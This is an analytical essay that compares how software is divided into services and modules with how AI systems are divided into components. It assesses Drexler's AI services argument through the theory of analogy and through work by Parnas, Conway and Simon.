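# Differences between dividing software into services and dividing AI capabilities into components

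## Software services, AI components and the ways each can be divided

Decomposition means dividing a large system into parts that people can build, understand or change separately. Software engineers have done this since at least the 1970s, and over the past fifteen years many have split large programs into services, which run on their own and send each other requests. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) also divide their systems, or at least depict them as divided. A product that looks like one assistant may contain several models, or one model in several roles. Some writers reason from software to AI. They expect advanced AI to consist of many specialised components because large software does, or they recommend that structure because they think it would make AI easier to inspect and contain. A well-known version is the engineer Eric Drexler's AI services model, which describes general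 intelligence as a set of task-focused AI services, including services that build new ones. Whether the reasoning holds depends a good deal on what counts as a part in each field.

### One shop, built twice

Suppose a company sells books online. Its program has to show a catalogue, work out prices, take payments and keep count of the stock. The programmers first write it as a monolith, one program that they build and deploy (install and start on the machines that serve customers) as a unit. Lewis and Fowler (2014) describe two consequences in *Microservices*, an early and influential account of the alternative. Any change, even to the wording of a receipt, means deploying a new version of the whole program. The company also has to run extra copies of the whole program even if the Christmas rush strains only the catalogue search.

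Programmers can keep a monolith tidy by dividing it into modules, which are parts that someone can understand and change with little knowledge of the others. For example, the rest of the program uses the pricing module through an interface, the agreed means by which one part of a system uses another. This interface is a function that takes a list of books and a customer number and returns an amount of money. The module also contains a discount table and a rounding rule, which no other code relies on. Engineers call this information hiding, although anyone at the company can open the file and read it. The pricing programmer can replace the table with a formula without anyone else having to edit their code. The programmers can also write a specification, a statement of what the module must do that lets anyone judge whether a given output is right. If three £10 books at a 10 per cent discount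 should cost £27, an answer of £27.30 is a bug.

This kind of hiding is easy to break. Someone writing the monthly sales report might read the discount table directly from the shared database because that is quicker than going through the interface. The report then fails when the pricing programmer renames a column. Lewis and Fowler point out that in most programming languages, often only documentation and discipline keep people from bypassing the interface.

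For the second version, the company splits the shop into services. A service is a part that runs separately and does a defined job on request. Pricing, payment and stock become separate programs, each with its own database, and they exchange requests over a network. The sales report can now reach the discount table only through a request to the pricing service. The payment team can release a new version while the rest of the shop keeps running, which engineers call independent deployment. An architecture of many small services, each changed and deployed independently, is called microservices.

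Dividing software into services also has drawbacks. A request over a network takes longer than a function call inside one program, so services have to make fewer and larger requests. Moving a job from one service to another is harder than moving it between modules. With separate databases, the payment service may record a sale a moment before the stock service lowers its count, so developers have to plan for a customer who buys the last copy in between. Teams also still depend on each other's interfaces. If the payment team changes its interface, the teams that use it have to change their code too. Sam Newman, who wrote a widely read book on microservices, calls them an "architecture of last resort" in API Evangelist's *Conversation with Sam Newman on Microservices* (2026) and thinks it unfortunate that they have become the default.

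Most of Newman's enterprise clients adopt microservices so that their teams can work without waiting for one another. A payment service, for example, therefore usually has its own code, running process and data, with one team responsible for all of it. In AI, the boundaries of code, process, data and team responsibility often don't coincide.

### How a network gets its abilities

A neural network's behavior comes from training rather than from rules that someone writes into it, such as a pricing rule. The network is a very large calculation arranged in layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies each number *x* from the previous layer by a number *w* called a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple fixed function *f* to the sum, so its output is *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …). The weights start out more or less random, and training adjusts them. For each example, a program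 measures how far the network's output is from the desired one, works out whether slightly raising or lowering each weight would have reduced the error, and changes every weight by a small step in that direction. It repeats this over billions or trillions of examples. For a language model, the example is a stretch of text and the desired output is the next word or piece of a word.

Between input and output, each layer turns the numbers it receives into new ones. A learned representation is the pattern of numbers a trained network uses to encode what it processes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, gives the example of an image network whose early layers might learn to detect edges and simple shapes, which deeper layers combine into faces or objects. These patterns come without names, unlike the columns in the shop's discount table, which a programmer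 named.

Training a leading model from scratch takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, so developers reuse what they have. The long first stage, pre-training, produces a base model with broad abilities. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further for a narrower purpose, such as reading radiology images, and may change every weight. Alternatively, the developer can freeze the base model and train only a small set of added weights, called an adapter, which people can attach or remove. The usual method is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). Distillation trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher" so that the student acquires much of the teacher's ability. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples. The student need not contain any of the teacher's weights. Joint training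 adjusts several components at once to improve the result of the whole, and engineers call it end-to-end training when it covers the entire system.

A model by itself only turns an input into an output. Products add more software around it. GPT-5, for example, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other parts. An agent is a language model run in a loop, with tools and instructions, to carry out a task. The surrounding software gives the model a prompt, which is the text it works from. If the output is a request for a web search, the software runs the search, adds the results to the prompt and runs the model again, repeating this process until the output is a final answer. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines agents in almost the same way, as large language models "autonomously using tools in a loop", in a passage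 that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on a blog in 2025. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* instead defines an agent by its behavior, as an AI that can make plans, adapt over many steps and act with little or no human oversight. Under either definition, two agents can run on the same model.

An AI component is a model, or a model in a particular role, that does one part of a larger system's work. Components can be hard to count because one model can fill several roles. Agents usually pass work to each other as text, and a transfer of work and context from one agent to another is called a handoff. Some researchers have models exchange their internal states instead of text, which is called latent communication.

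### Four things called decomposition

In AI, the word "component" covers at least four arrangements: parts inside one network, separately trained models that pass work along, fine-tuned variants of one base model, and one unchanged model that developers assign several roles through prompts.

Engineers design some networks with separate parts. Mixture-of-experts networks, for example, send each piece of text through only some of their blocks. Parts can also arise without anyone designing them. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, looked for such parts in six language models of 24 to 123 billion weights. They used 46 tasks covering language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning. For each task they wrote pairs of nearly identical problems with different right answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, and estimated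 how much each neuron contributed to the right answer. They compared the top 0.1 per cent of neurons for each task and found an average overlap of 12.9 per cent between tasks in the same domain and 3.0 per cent between tasks in different domains. When they overwrote one task's top neurons with values from the other problem in the pair, accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points on other tasks in that domain and 2.5 points on tasks from other domains.

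That is good evidence of a division of labour, though a less sharp one than the shop's. For social and physical reasoning, the damage within the domain was only about four times the damage outside it. The experiment also shows only that someone can break one group of neurons while mostly sparing the rest, not that someone could rewrite one group while knowing little about the others. The number of parts also depends on how finely one sorts the neurons. *Discovering Decoupled Functional Modules in Large Language Models* (2026) sorted them into ten groups and found one large group for algorithmic programming, which split into several when it sorted them into twenty.

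The remaining arrangements all involve boxes that pass work to one another, and engineers can draw all of them with the same diagram.

### A research assistant, drawn once and built three ways

An AI research assistant can be divided into three components. The first searches for documents, the second reads them and selects what is relevant to the user's question, and the third writes a report. The second component may send the task back to the first if the documents contain too little useful information.

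A developer can build an AI system from separately trained models. Asai, He and colleagues (2024) built *OpenScholar*, an assistant for scientific literature, roughly this way. Its retriever, which the team made by further training an existing search model on scientific papers, picks 100 candidate passages from a store of 45 million papers, and web and keyword searches add more. A reranker, developed from a different model, processes each passage together with the question and scores its relevance. A language model then drafts an answer, generates up to three comments on the draft and revises it. The team could replace its own 8-billion-weight writing model with OpenAI's GPT-4o and keep the search components, much as an online shop might replace its payment service. The components were not developed entirely independently, however, because the team used Llama 3 models to generate training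 data for both the reranker and the writing model.

The boxes in a component diagram can instead be fine-tuned variants of one base model. In *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training*, Park, Cho and Lee (2026) used a searcher and an answer generator. In their main experiments, a single model played both roles, and each training step added the two roles' errors together and adjusted the one set of weights. In a comparison run, each role had its own adapter on the same base model, Qwen3-8B. The shared version did slightly better early in training, but the separate adapters then overtook it. Both versions had the same diagram, with one box for the searcher and one for the generator. Training still linked the separate adapters, because the searcher earned a reward only when an outside check found its evidence sufficient and the generator did not decline to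 answer.

The number of boxes in a workflow diagram need not match the number of adapters. In *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?*, Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran the same workflows with an untrained base model in every role, with one trained adapter for all roles, and with one adapter for each type of role. In the last setup, three workers shown side by side in the diagram shared an adapter because they were the same type.

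The easiest way to divide an AI system into components is to give the same model a different prompt for each role. Câmara, Slot and Zavrel (2026), in *Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research*, built an assistant with an orchestrator that plans the searches, readers that extract evidence, an aggregator that merges it and a writer. All of them use OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, and in the simplest version the writer differs from the aggregator by little more than a sentence of instructions. Prompts can still matter a lot. On a scale from 0 to 1, the system scored 0.513 with minimal prompts and 0.705 after an automatic procedure rewrote them, although the test had only 50 questions and GPT-4.1-mini was also the judge. In *Symphony-Coord* (2026), a router chooses among five "agents" that each have their own identification number and prompt but all use the same copy of DeepSeek-V3.

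*Stronger-MAS* (2025) describes a single model shared by all agents as a predominant approach, and *Modeling User-System Behavior for Training-free Building of Private Domain Conversational Agents* (2025) notes that agents under an orchestrator often differ only by prompt or light fine-tuning. The latter paper cites MetaGPT, whose agents act as project manager, architect and engineer, as an example of the orchestrator pattern. *Understanding Multi-Agent Reasoning with Large Language Models for Cartoon VQA* (2026) lists MetaGPT among the systems that give each agent a distinct model, and the agents' job titles don't show whether they share one.

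### Where the boundaries are

Components shown separately in the diagram may or may not have separate weights, training or owners. The versions of the research assistant differ in all three respects.

| System | Boxes | Weights | Training | Owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asai and colleagues, with GPT-4o as writer | Retriever, reranker, writer | Three networks | Separate | OpenAI owns the writer; the research team built the rest |
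| Park and colleagues, shared version | Searcher, generator | One model | One combined update | Base model from the Qwen team, further training by the researchers |
| Park and colleagues, adapter version | Searcher, generator | One base, two adapters | Linked by the rewards | As above |
| Câmara and colleagues | Orchestrator, reader, aggregator, writer | One model | No further training; only prompts change | OpenAI owns the model, the developers wrote the prompts |

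Agents with separate prompts can still share one model's weights, a distinction that writers on the subject do not always make. Tang and Runkler (2026), in *LLM-Based Agentic Systems for Software Engineering*, call systems of several agents "inherently modular", arguing that developers can upgrade one agent by fine-tuning or prompting without affecting the entire system. This is true of prompting in the sense that editing the writer agent's prompt leaves the reader agent's prompt unchanged. But if both agents run on the same model, fine-tuning it for the writer also changes the reader, unless the developer puts the change in an adapter that only the writer uses.

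Some researchers explicitly distinguish the number of model calls, roles and models. In one arrangement in *Not Every Agent Needs the Strongest Model* (2026), three agents each analyse a task, look at one another's answers and try again. This arrangement has three roles and uses six model calls, and the experimenters could assign the same model to every role or different models to different roles.

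The number of models in an AI system need not match the number of organisations behind it. In the passage that Willison quotes, Anthropic's research product uses one Claude model for the lead agent and another for the subordinate agents, so one company owns both models. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) describes a medical transcription app in which one organisation pre-trains a language model, another fine-tunes it and two hospitals supply the data, so four organisations contribute to a single set of weights. The paper compares the result to a blended soup rather than Lego bricks, because someone who has only the finished model cannot easily tell which contributor is responsible for which part of its behaviour.

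The developers of the prompted research assistant control its four prompts, but OpenAI controls the model that all four use. A new version of GPT-4.1-mini would therefore change the orchestrator, the readers, the aggregator and the writer at the same time. Prompts that work well with one model may fail with its replacement, which Câmara and colleagues give as one reason for rewriting prompts automatically.

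## The argument from software history to the structure of AI

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) bases its AI services model on how engineers produce AI systems and what people use them for. Drexler developed the model in reply to a common picture of advanced AI, in which a single machine learns, plans and pursues goals across every subject. A language translation service, one of the main examples, might draw on more history, law and chemistry than any human translator, but it would still only turn one text into another. In this model, when no existing service covers a task, another service builds one that does.

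Much of the report reasons from how AI research works. Two short sections reason from software engineering.

### Drexler's argument in steps

Drexler doesn't number the steps, but in order they run roughly as follows.

1. In human organisations and in computing, complex services work by employing and coordinating simpler services.
2. Over decades of expensive effort, software engineers found that they had to break high-level functions into lower-level ones to make large systems comprehensible, implementable and maintainable.
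3. The principles they relied on are modularity, which means partitioning what a system does, and abstraction, which means using a part for its function without depending on how it works inside. Both are extremely general.
4. Developers build and deploy AI services among other software services, and software is a model for how complex information services emerge and evolve.
5. Therefore modularity and abstraction will scale to superintelligent systems, and the architecture of complex services will be "neither atomized nor monolithic".

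Step 4 combines an observation with an analogy. AI products such as ChatGPT do run among other software, but this is little evidence about the structure of the network, since a company can put one enormous network behind an interface and sell it as a service. The argument therefore depends on the analogy. Step 2 describes what division did for software engineers, and step 5 follows only if the builders of advanced AI have much the same needs. Drexler leaves this premise unstated, and the main reason to accept it in this passage is that the principles are general.

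The conclusion also rules out very little. A giant network with a search tool and a calculator is neither atomized nor monolithic, and the same is true of a collection of ten thousand small networks. Drexler is more definite a few lines earlier, where he predicts that services such as translation, theorem proving and aircraft design "will or readily could be" developed as substantially distinct computational systems. But by writing "readily could be", he commits himself only to such a design being possible.

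Another difficulty is that services are hard to count. Drexler follows good engineering practice in defining a service by what it does and deliberately leaving its implementation open. But the research assistant that Câmara and colleagues built performs four services with one model, so the count depends on whether we count functions or sets of weights. A forecast about functions is almost bound to come true, since anyone can list the jobs that a capable system does, so the forecast worth testing is whether separate systems will do those jobs.

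Drexler has other reasons for expecting separate systems, and they don't depend on software history. People can study organic chemistry and financial management in parallel because neither subject depends much on the other, and Drexler thinks similar considerations apply to machine learning. He also expects developers to combine components they already have rather than divide up a universal system, so a self-driving car that talks to its passengers will contain vision, planning and speech components. Rohin Shah, summarizing the report on the forum LessWrong, replied that systems trained end to end tend to beat structured ones, an objection that depends on how well joint training works.

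### A forecast and a claimed benefit

Drexler says the services model is meant both to describe and to prescribe. He predicts that developers will build advanced AI from components, and he recommends this approach on the claim that people will find such AI easier to understand and contain. He calls the match between prediction and recommendation fortunate, because developers will adopt a safety strategy more readily if it fits what they were already doing.

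A software team that can no longer follow its own program has a reason to divide it into parts that it can follow, so the benefit of easier understanding helped to cause the structure. In AI, the structure and its benefits may not go together. A developer might send easy questions to a small model and hard ones to a large model purely to save money, and end up with many components but no better idea of what any of them is doing. Or divided AI might be easier to contain but cost more or perform worse, in which case companies would build undivided AI. Anyone who wanted containment would then have to argue for rules or standards.

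The two claims also need different evidence. Testing the forecast means looking at what developers build and what it costs them, while testing the benefit means finding out whether inspectors can locate faults in a divided system and whether its boundaries stop those faults from spreading. A thousand products, each built from several models, would support the forecast without establishing the benefit. Drexler doesn't treat the benefit as automatic, and warns that coupled services could develop unintended, agent-like behaviour.

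Later writers have made both claims in new forms. In 2024, researchers at Berkeley argued for "compound AI systems", products that combine several models with search and other tools. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (Belova, Kansal and colleagues, 2026) proposed replacing the single giant language model with "societies" of small ones, each superhuman in one domain. A front-end model would split a user's question into parts, send each part to a suitable specialist and combine the answers. To train a specialist, developers would write down the structure of its field, for example as a knowledge graph (a map of concepts and the relations between them), and then generate training exercises from it. The small models could run on phones.

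Belova and colleagues think the present course of AI development is running into limits on electricity, water and good data. This is the closest they come to a forecast, and the rest of their argument is closer to a recommendation. They also claim that a "lego-like design" would make validation easier and the whole system more interpretable.

Hardly any of their argument depends on software history, so their proposal could succeed even if Drexler's software argument failed. They compare their specialists to people in a society, who become expert in narrow fields and cooperate, and they rely mostly on arguments about cost and the quality of reasoning. The proposal's weak point is the premise that current language models reason deeply only in fields like mathematics and coding, which already have rigorous abstractions. They wrote that in March 2026, and general models have improved a good deal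 since. In 2019 Drexler could still describe generality as "a challenge, not a default", but in 2023, as their own history of the field notes, a Microsoft Research team tested GPT-4 and found broad ability in mathematics, coding, vision, medicine and law, without specialised training.

*Moving From Monolithic To Microservices Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) draws on software history much more directly. It recounts how companies such as Netflix and Airbnb began with monoliths, which were simple to test and debug but became costly to scale and slow to develop as they grew. Moving to microservices made the software more scalable, quicker to change and more resilient. The paper presents this history as background for making the same move with systems of AI agents. The history is a useful guide to AI only if the analogy between the two is sound.

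### When an analogy supports its conclusion

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes the form of an argument by analogy. A source resembles a target in certain known respects, and the source has some further feature, so the target probably has that feature too, or something like it. Here the source is large software, the target is advanced AI, and the further feature is that engineers build it from parts.

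Counting resemblances can make such an argument look stronger than it is. Software and AI both run on computers, come from technology companies, and serve requests over the internet. But an additional resemblance can make a conclusion less likely, as an example in the encyclopedia shows. The example is an argument that simple life might exist on Mars because microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes. Mars is colder today than it was 3.5 billion years ago, so it resembles Antarctica more closely now than it did then. Yet the early, warmer planet was more likely to have had life, because cold hinders life.

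The philosopher Mary Hesse offered a better method in 1966. Hesse separated horizontal relations, which are the resemblances between source and target, from vertical relations, which hold among the features of one side. Earth has a moon and Mars has moons, which is a horizontal relation. If having a moon helped life to begin on Earth, that would be a vertical one. Hesse set three conditions for a good scientific analogy:

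- The two sides share observable properties.
- The vertical relations are causal, so that the known similarities have some causal connection with the feature that the argument carries over.
- Nobody has shown that the target lacks an essential property or causal relation of the source.

Physicists once relied on an analogy between heat and a flowing fluid. In Hesse's view, the analogy became unacceptable once they discovered that heat is not conserved, because conservation was central to the theory of fluid flow.

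According to the encyclopedia, all three conditions are too strict. Mathematicians reason well by analogy without relying on observable properties or causes. Benjamin Franklin predicted in 1749 that pointed rods would attract lightning, because lightning shared twelve properties with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory and pointed metal attracted that fluid. He knew of no causal link between those twelve properties and attraction to pointed metal, but his prediction was still reasonable to test. Whether a difference is essential depends on the inference being made. Of all rectangles with the same perimeter, the square has the largest area, which suggests that of all boxes with the same surface area, the cube has the largest volume. Rectangles and boxes differ in many ways, but a difference weakens this inference only if the proof about rectangles relied on a feature that boxes lack.

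The philosopher Paul Bartha built a test on that last point. The first step is to state how the known similarities are connected to the further feature in the source. The second is to check whether the same kind of connection could hold in the target, or whether some "critical disanalogy" blocks it. For software, the connection is causal. Engineers divided programs for reasons that historians of the subject know fairly well, so the argument need not rest on correlation alone, as Franklin's did. A difference between software services and AI components therefore matters to the argument only if it affects a cause that led engineers to divide software.

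A difference can weaken the argument by removing the cause, or by adding something that works against it, as cold works against life on Mars. A difference that strengthens the cause helps the argument. Some obvious differences do neither. Large AI models run mostly on graphics processors and most business software doesn't, but the kind of chip wasn't the reason developers split online shops into services. The relevance of other differences has to be shown. For example, developers write programs but train networks, which matters to the argument only through its effects, such as if training makes it harder to change one part without changing the others.

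An argument that fails this rule may still have a true conclusion. Even if every cause that divided software into services were missing in AI, developers might still build AI from parts for other reasons, such as the energy savings that Belova and colleagues hope for.

### What drove engineers to divide programs

Six causes come up often in accounts of software design. The table illustrates them with the online shop from the previous section, and its last column shows whether each cause requires services or only modules.

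| Cause | How it favours division | What it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Limited human understanding | A programmer can work on pricing without keeping the whole shop in mind | Modules |
| Independent teams | The payment and stock teams don't have to wait for each other | Modules help, services go further |
| Independent change | The company can release a new payment system on its own | Services |
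| Separate scaling | The company can run more copies of the catalogue search at Christmas, and of nothing else | Services |
| Reuse | Another program can use the same pricing code | Modules, as shared code |
| Fault isolation | A crash in book recommendations need not stop payments | Services, with a fallback |

*Balancing Microservices and Monolithic Architectures* (Nuthalapati, 2026) collects cases for several of these. Netflix began its seven-year move out of a monolith after a corrupted database stopped DVD shipments for about three days in 2008. Atlassian, which makes the project-tracking program Jira, went from about 15 microservices in January 2016 to more than 1,300, and reports that its teams can now release features to one service without a joint release. These are the companies' own accounts, and there is no comparison showing how Netflix would have done if it had kept the monolith.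 Nuthalapati also notes that fault isolation works only if the services that call a failed service have a fallback, such as showing a standard list of bestsellers when recommendations are down.

The evidence on scaling is more controlled but more mixed. In an experiment that Nuthalapati cites, microservices handled more requests than a monolith under heavy simultaneous use, but the monolith did better on a single machine. *An Empirical Comparison of Monolithic and Microservices Architectures for an E-Commerce Application* (2026) likewise finds across earlier studies that which design performs better depends heavily on the workload and on how developers deploy the software.

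Communication and coordination are harder between services, which weighs against all six causes. Each service has to check who is calling it, encrypt the traffic and keep a log. Two services may use different data formats or different versions of an interface, and testing each service by itself won't catch the mismatch. Someone tracing one customer's failed order may have to follow it through dozens of services. Changes that span several services are also harder to make. A programmer can rename a field throughout a monolith in one step. With services, as Felisberto notes in *The trade-offs between Monolithic vs. Distributed Architectures* (2024), nobody can make the change everywhere at once, so teams have to agree on an order and keep the system working in the meantime.

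A team at Amazon's Prime Video found that these costs can be large. Its tool for monitoring the quality of live streams ran a set of detectors as separate cloud functions under a coordinating service, and stored intermediate data in Amazon's online storage. The many calls made the coordinating service a bottleneck and a large expense. The team moved the detectors into one process, and its infrastructure costs fell by more than 90 per cent. The tool was only one part of Prime Video, and it was an unusually bad fit for services because its parts had to exchange data constantly.

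Some software companies have split their programs into services, and some have later merged them again. Netflix and Atlassian split their monoliths in the 2010s. *From Microservice to Monolith* (Su, Li and Taibi, 2024) reports that returns to the monolith have become more frequent and analyses four cases, including Istio, a tool for managing the traffic between microservices. The usual reasons were cost, complexity, scalability, performance and a poor match with how the organisation worked. Four cases can't show how common such returns are, and services remain widespread. *Beyond the Hype*, a review of 51 academic and industry sources from Tampere University, finds that several organisations adopted microservices without the technical platform or team structure to support them. Some developers now avoid a permanent choice. *A Consolidated Deployment Edition of a Microservice Core-Banking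 Platform* (2026) describes a banking system that ships both as separate services and packed into three host programs. This history looks like a trade-off that companies settle differently as their size, traffic and tools change, rather than a trend towards ever smaller parts.

This weakens the simple story in which monoliths give way to microservices more than it weakens Drexler's argument. A company that returns to a monolith changes how it deploys its program but can still keep the code in tidy modules. The Prime Video team, for example, still had detectors after putting them in one process. Drexler's step 3 is about modularity and abstraction, and the swings don't suggest that programmers have given those up. The swings do undermine the expectation of "substantially distinct computational systems", because how far engineers separate the parts of a program has depended on the balance between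 the reasons for separating them and the drawbacks at the time.

AI could shift that balance in either direction. A cause that led a bookshop to divide its software into services may barely apply to a set of language models, or may apply more strongly, and the overhead of passing work between parts may also rise or fall. A comparison of software services and AI components should therefore identify which of these causes each difference removes, weakens or strengthens.

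## Human designers and the limits that made software modular

If engineers divided the programs they wrote mainly because nobody can keep a large one in mind, AI may lack that reason for division, since training, not a person, sets a neural network's weights, and no one could follow them by reading. Two papers from around 1970, one on what a part should hide and the other on who builds it, still supply much of the standard explanation for why programs are divided as they are.

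### Two ways to divide an index

*On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972) divides the same small program into modules in two ways. The program makes an index in which a reader can look up a title under any of its words. It moves the first word of each title to the end and repeats this until every word has come first, so "The Old Library" also gives "Old Library The" and "Library The Old". Then it prints all the lines in alphabetical order.

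The conventional division follows the steps of the work. One module reads the titles into memory, another works out the shifted lines, another sorts them, another prints them, and a control module runs the rest in order. The first four modules share tables in memory, so everyone who writes one of these modules has to know the layout of those tables.

Parnas preferred to start by listing the decisions that were likely to change, then give each one to a single module, which hides it from the others. In this version, only a line-storage module depends on how the text is stored in memory. The other modules call a function that returns, say, the third character of the second word of line 40. Parnas considered five likely changes, and the table shows which modules a programmer would have to edit for each.

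| Decision that might change | If modules follow the steps | If modules hide decisions |
|---|---|---|
| The format of the incoming text | Input | Input |
| Keeping all the lines in memory at once | Every module | Line storage |
| Packing four characters into each unit of memory | Every module | Line storage |
| Indexing the shifted lines instead of storing them in full | Shifter, sorter, printer | Shifter |
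| Sorting everything before printing starts | Sorter, printer | Sorter |

The better division does not benefit the running program. Parnas points out that the two versions could be identical once assembled, because the runnable form only has to run, while people use other forms of the program to understand and change it. He wanted a tool that would blend the modules' code during assembly, since constant calls to small functions would slow the program down. The boundaries would then be clear only in the text that programmers work on.

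A trained network has no such text. Its developers have the training program and the data, but neither lists the network's parts, so they can only divide the network in its runnable form.

### Committees and compilers

In a 1968 article, reprinted in Softpanorama's *Conway law*, Melvin Conway argued that organisations produce designs that copy their own communication structure, a claim now known as Conway's law. Conway asks the reader to draw a system with a dot for each part and a line between any two parts that exchange something. Some group designed each part, and the designers of two parts that exchange data had to agree on how, so a line implies communication between two groups, or within one group that designed both parts. Conway's best-known example is a contractor that had eight people to write two compilers, which are programs that translate a programming language into machine instructions.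 Five people worked on the COBOL compiler, which ran in five phases, and three worked on the ALGOL compiler, which ran in three.

That is an anecdote, and Conway admits in a footnote that the general argument may be trivial, depending on what counts as negotiation between groups. Softpanorama also cites a Harvard Business School study in which distributed teams tended to develop more modular products.

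According to Conway, designers start to delegate when a system approaches the limits of what they can comprehend. Communication then becomes the problem, because *n* people form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, which is 28 for eight people and 4,950 for a hundred. Large organisations therefore restrict who deals with whom, and these restrictions shape the design.

Conway's argument has little bearing on the inside of a network. If one group designs several parts of a system, those parts all correspond to a single point in a diagram of the organisation. If one group designs everything, the whole organisation is a single point, which is compatible with any system structure. A single training run resembles that case. The law is more relevant to the software that people build around a network, or to a company where separate teams train specialist models.

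### If nobody writes the parts

One argument against modular AI is that software is modular because of human limits that don't apply to training. People can attend to only a few things at a time, so engineers divide programs into pieces that a person can understand. Training adjusts billions of weights without anyone understanding the intermediate results, so on this argument, there is no reason to expect the same division in AI.

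In *Escaping the Anthropomorphic Trap*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) make a version of this argument about AI agents that write software. They trace modules, information hiding and microservices to the limits of human working memory, which the psychologist George Miller put at "seven, plus or minus two" items in 1956. A language model can process up to millions of tokens (words or pieces of words) at once. They argue that hiding part of a program from such a model blindfolds it. In one of their scenarios, an agent needs the expiry date of some food, but the interface passes only the weight. The agent therefore encodes the date in spare decimal places, sending 1.25 kg as 1.250001719842 kg. Another agent later tidies up the number and destroys the date.

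That scenario is invented, and the article is a perspective piece without experiments. The article also concedes that modules limit unintended interactions, help with verification and let parts change independently. This concession seriously weakens the argument. Changing the memory layout in Parnas's step-by-step version means editing every module, whoever does the editing. An agent may work faster than a person, but it still has to find every place that needs an edit and get each one right.

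Information hiding doesn't stop anyone from reading the code. An agent working in the same repository can read the line-storage module. It can't read the code of another company's payment service because of security and commercial secrecy, which a larger memory wouldn't remove.

The argument is stronger when applied to weights. Training doesn't require anyone to understand one part of the network before working on the next, or the designers of two layers to agree on a format. Limited human understanding is therefore no longer a reason to divide a network while building it, though division might still suit the tasks the network performs.

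### The watchmakers in numbers

*The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) gives a reason for dividing a system into parts that doesn't depend on anyone's understanding of it. It describes two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Phone calls keep interrupting them, and when Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls to pieces. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins these in tens into larger units, and joins ten larger units into a watch. This takes 111 assemblies (100 + 10 + 1) instead of one, but an interruption destroys only the assembly Hora is working on.

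Let *p* be the chance of an interruption while a watchmaker adds one part. Simon took *p* = 0.01 and estimated that Tempus would need about 4,000 times as long as Hora. The estimate is too high, as Saltzer (1996), in *Suggestions for classroom discussion*, explains in teaching notes for a course at MIT. The correct calculation starts from *S*ₖ, the average number of steps needed to get *k* parts together. To add the last part, the watchmaker must first have *k* − 1 parts together and then avoid an interruption. This takes 1/(1 − *p*) tries on average, and each try starts from nothing:

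*S*ₖ = (1 + *S*ₖ₋₁)/(1 − *p*), with *S*₀ = 0,

which works out as *S*ₖ = ((1 − *p*)⁻ᵏ − 1)/*p*. Tempus needs *S*₁₀₀₀ steps and Hora needs 111 × *S*₁₀. For *p* = 0.01 Tempus takes nearly 2,000 times as long, about half of Simon's figure. The same formula gives very different results for other values of *p*.

| Chance of interruption per part | Steps for Tempus | Steps for Hora | Tempus's time relative to Hora's |
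|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2,316,257 | 1,174 | About 1,970 times |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,720 | 1,116 | 1.5 times |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,052 | 1,111 | 0.95 times |

When interruptions are rare, Tempus is faster, because Hora has to do some extra joining. The break-even point is about one interruption per 4,800 parts. So the parable shows the value of stable parts mainly for work that is easily lost when left unfinished.

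Developers save copies of a network's weights during training, so a crash loses only the work since the last copy. This works even if the network has no separate parts. The parable fits the development of AI products better. If a company's new research assistant fails, the company can still use its search component in the next one.

Simon's other example comes closer to how training works. A safe has ten dials with 100 settings each. A thief who tries combinations blindly needs about 50 billion billion attempts on average. If each dial clicks at its correct setting, the thief can set them one by one in about 500 attempts. The error signal for each weight during training is a little like a click. Weights affect one another far more than the dials do, so the signal is reliable only for small changes to the weights. But it lets training improve a network without first finding parts that can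 be finished separately.

### Whether tasks come apart by themselves

Simon's most relevant idea here is near-decomposability. He imagines an insulated building with thick-walled rooms, each divided into cubicles by thin partitions. In his table of heat flows, the figure is 100 for neighbouring cubicles in the same room and at most 2 for cubicles in different rooms. Each room reaches an even temperature within hours, but the temperatures of different rooms take days to converge. Each room therefore behaves almost independently in the short run and is affected by the others only through their average temperatures in the long run, so one thermometer per room is enough.

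Simon suspected that much of the world is like this building and that "most things are only weakly connected with most other things". If tasks are also weakly connected, a system that learns them might handle them separately even if no human designed it. But Simon left open whether people can understand the world because it has this structure, or see this structure because they fail to notice whatever lacks it. Saltzer suggests that the weather may be an example of the second possibility. He thinks meteorologists model it in levels because that makes the model tractable, not because the weather itself has levels.

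In emails after Rohin Shah's summary of the AI services model, Drexler and Shah disagreed about why competencies such as organic synthesis, ancient Greek and traffic planning would have few direct links. Drexler thinks the tasks themselves make the links sparse, whatever the limits of human minds. Shah attributes the sparseness to human cognitive limits, but admits to not knowing how to argue the point further. Shah notes that academics who work across fields sometimes make large contributions that specialists couldn't, which suggests that ways of solving problems carry over between fields. Shah adds that people may break big tasks into pieces only because their brains are too small to benefit from handling them whole. Given enough data, computing power and model capacity, Shah expects an integrated system to do better at any particular task, although a structured one would cope better with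 unfamiliar conditions.

Drexler and Shah may be talking about different links between subjects. Drexler's point is that a chemist planning a synthesis rarely needs Greek. Shah's is closer to the idea that the same chemist might use a habit, such as checking extreme cases, that also helps with traffic planning. A network could share a great deal of general problem-solving machinery across subjects and still pass little information between chemistry and Greek.

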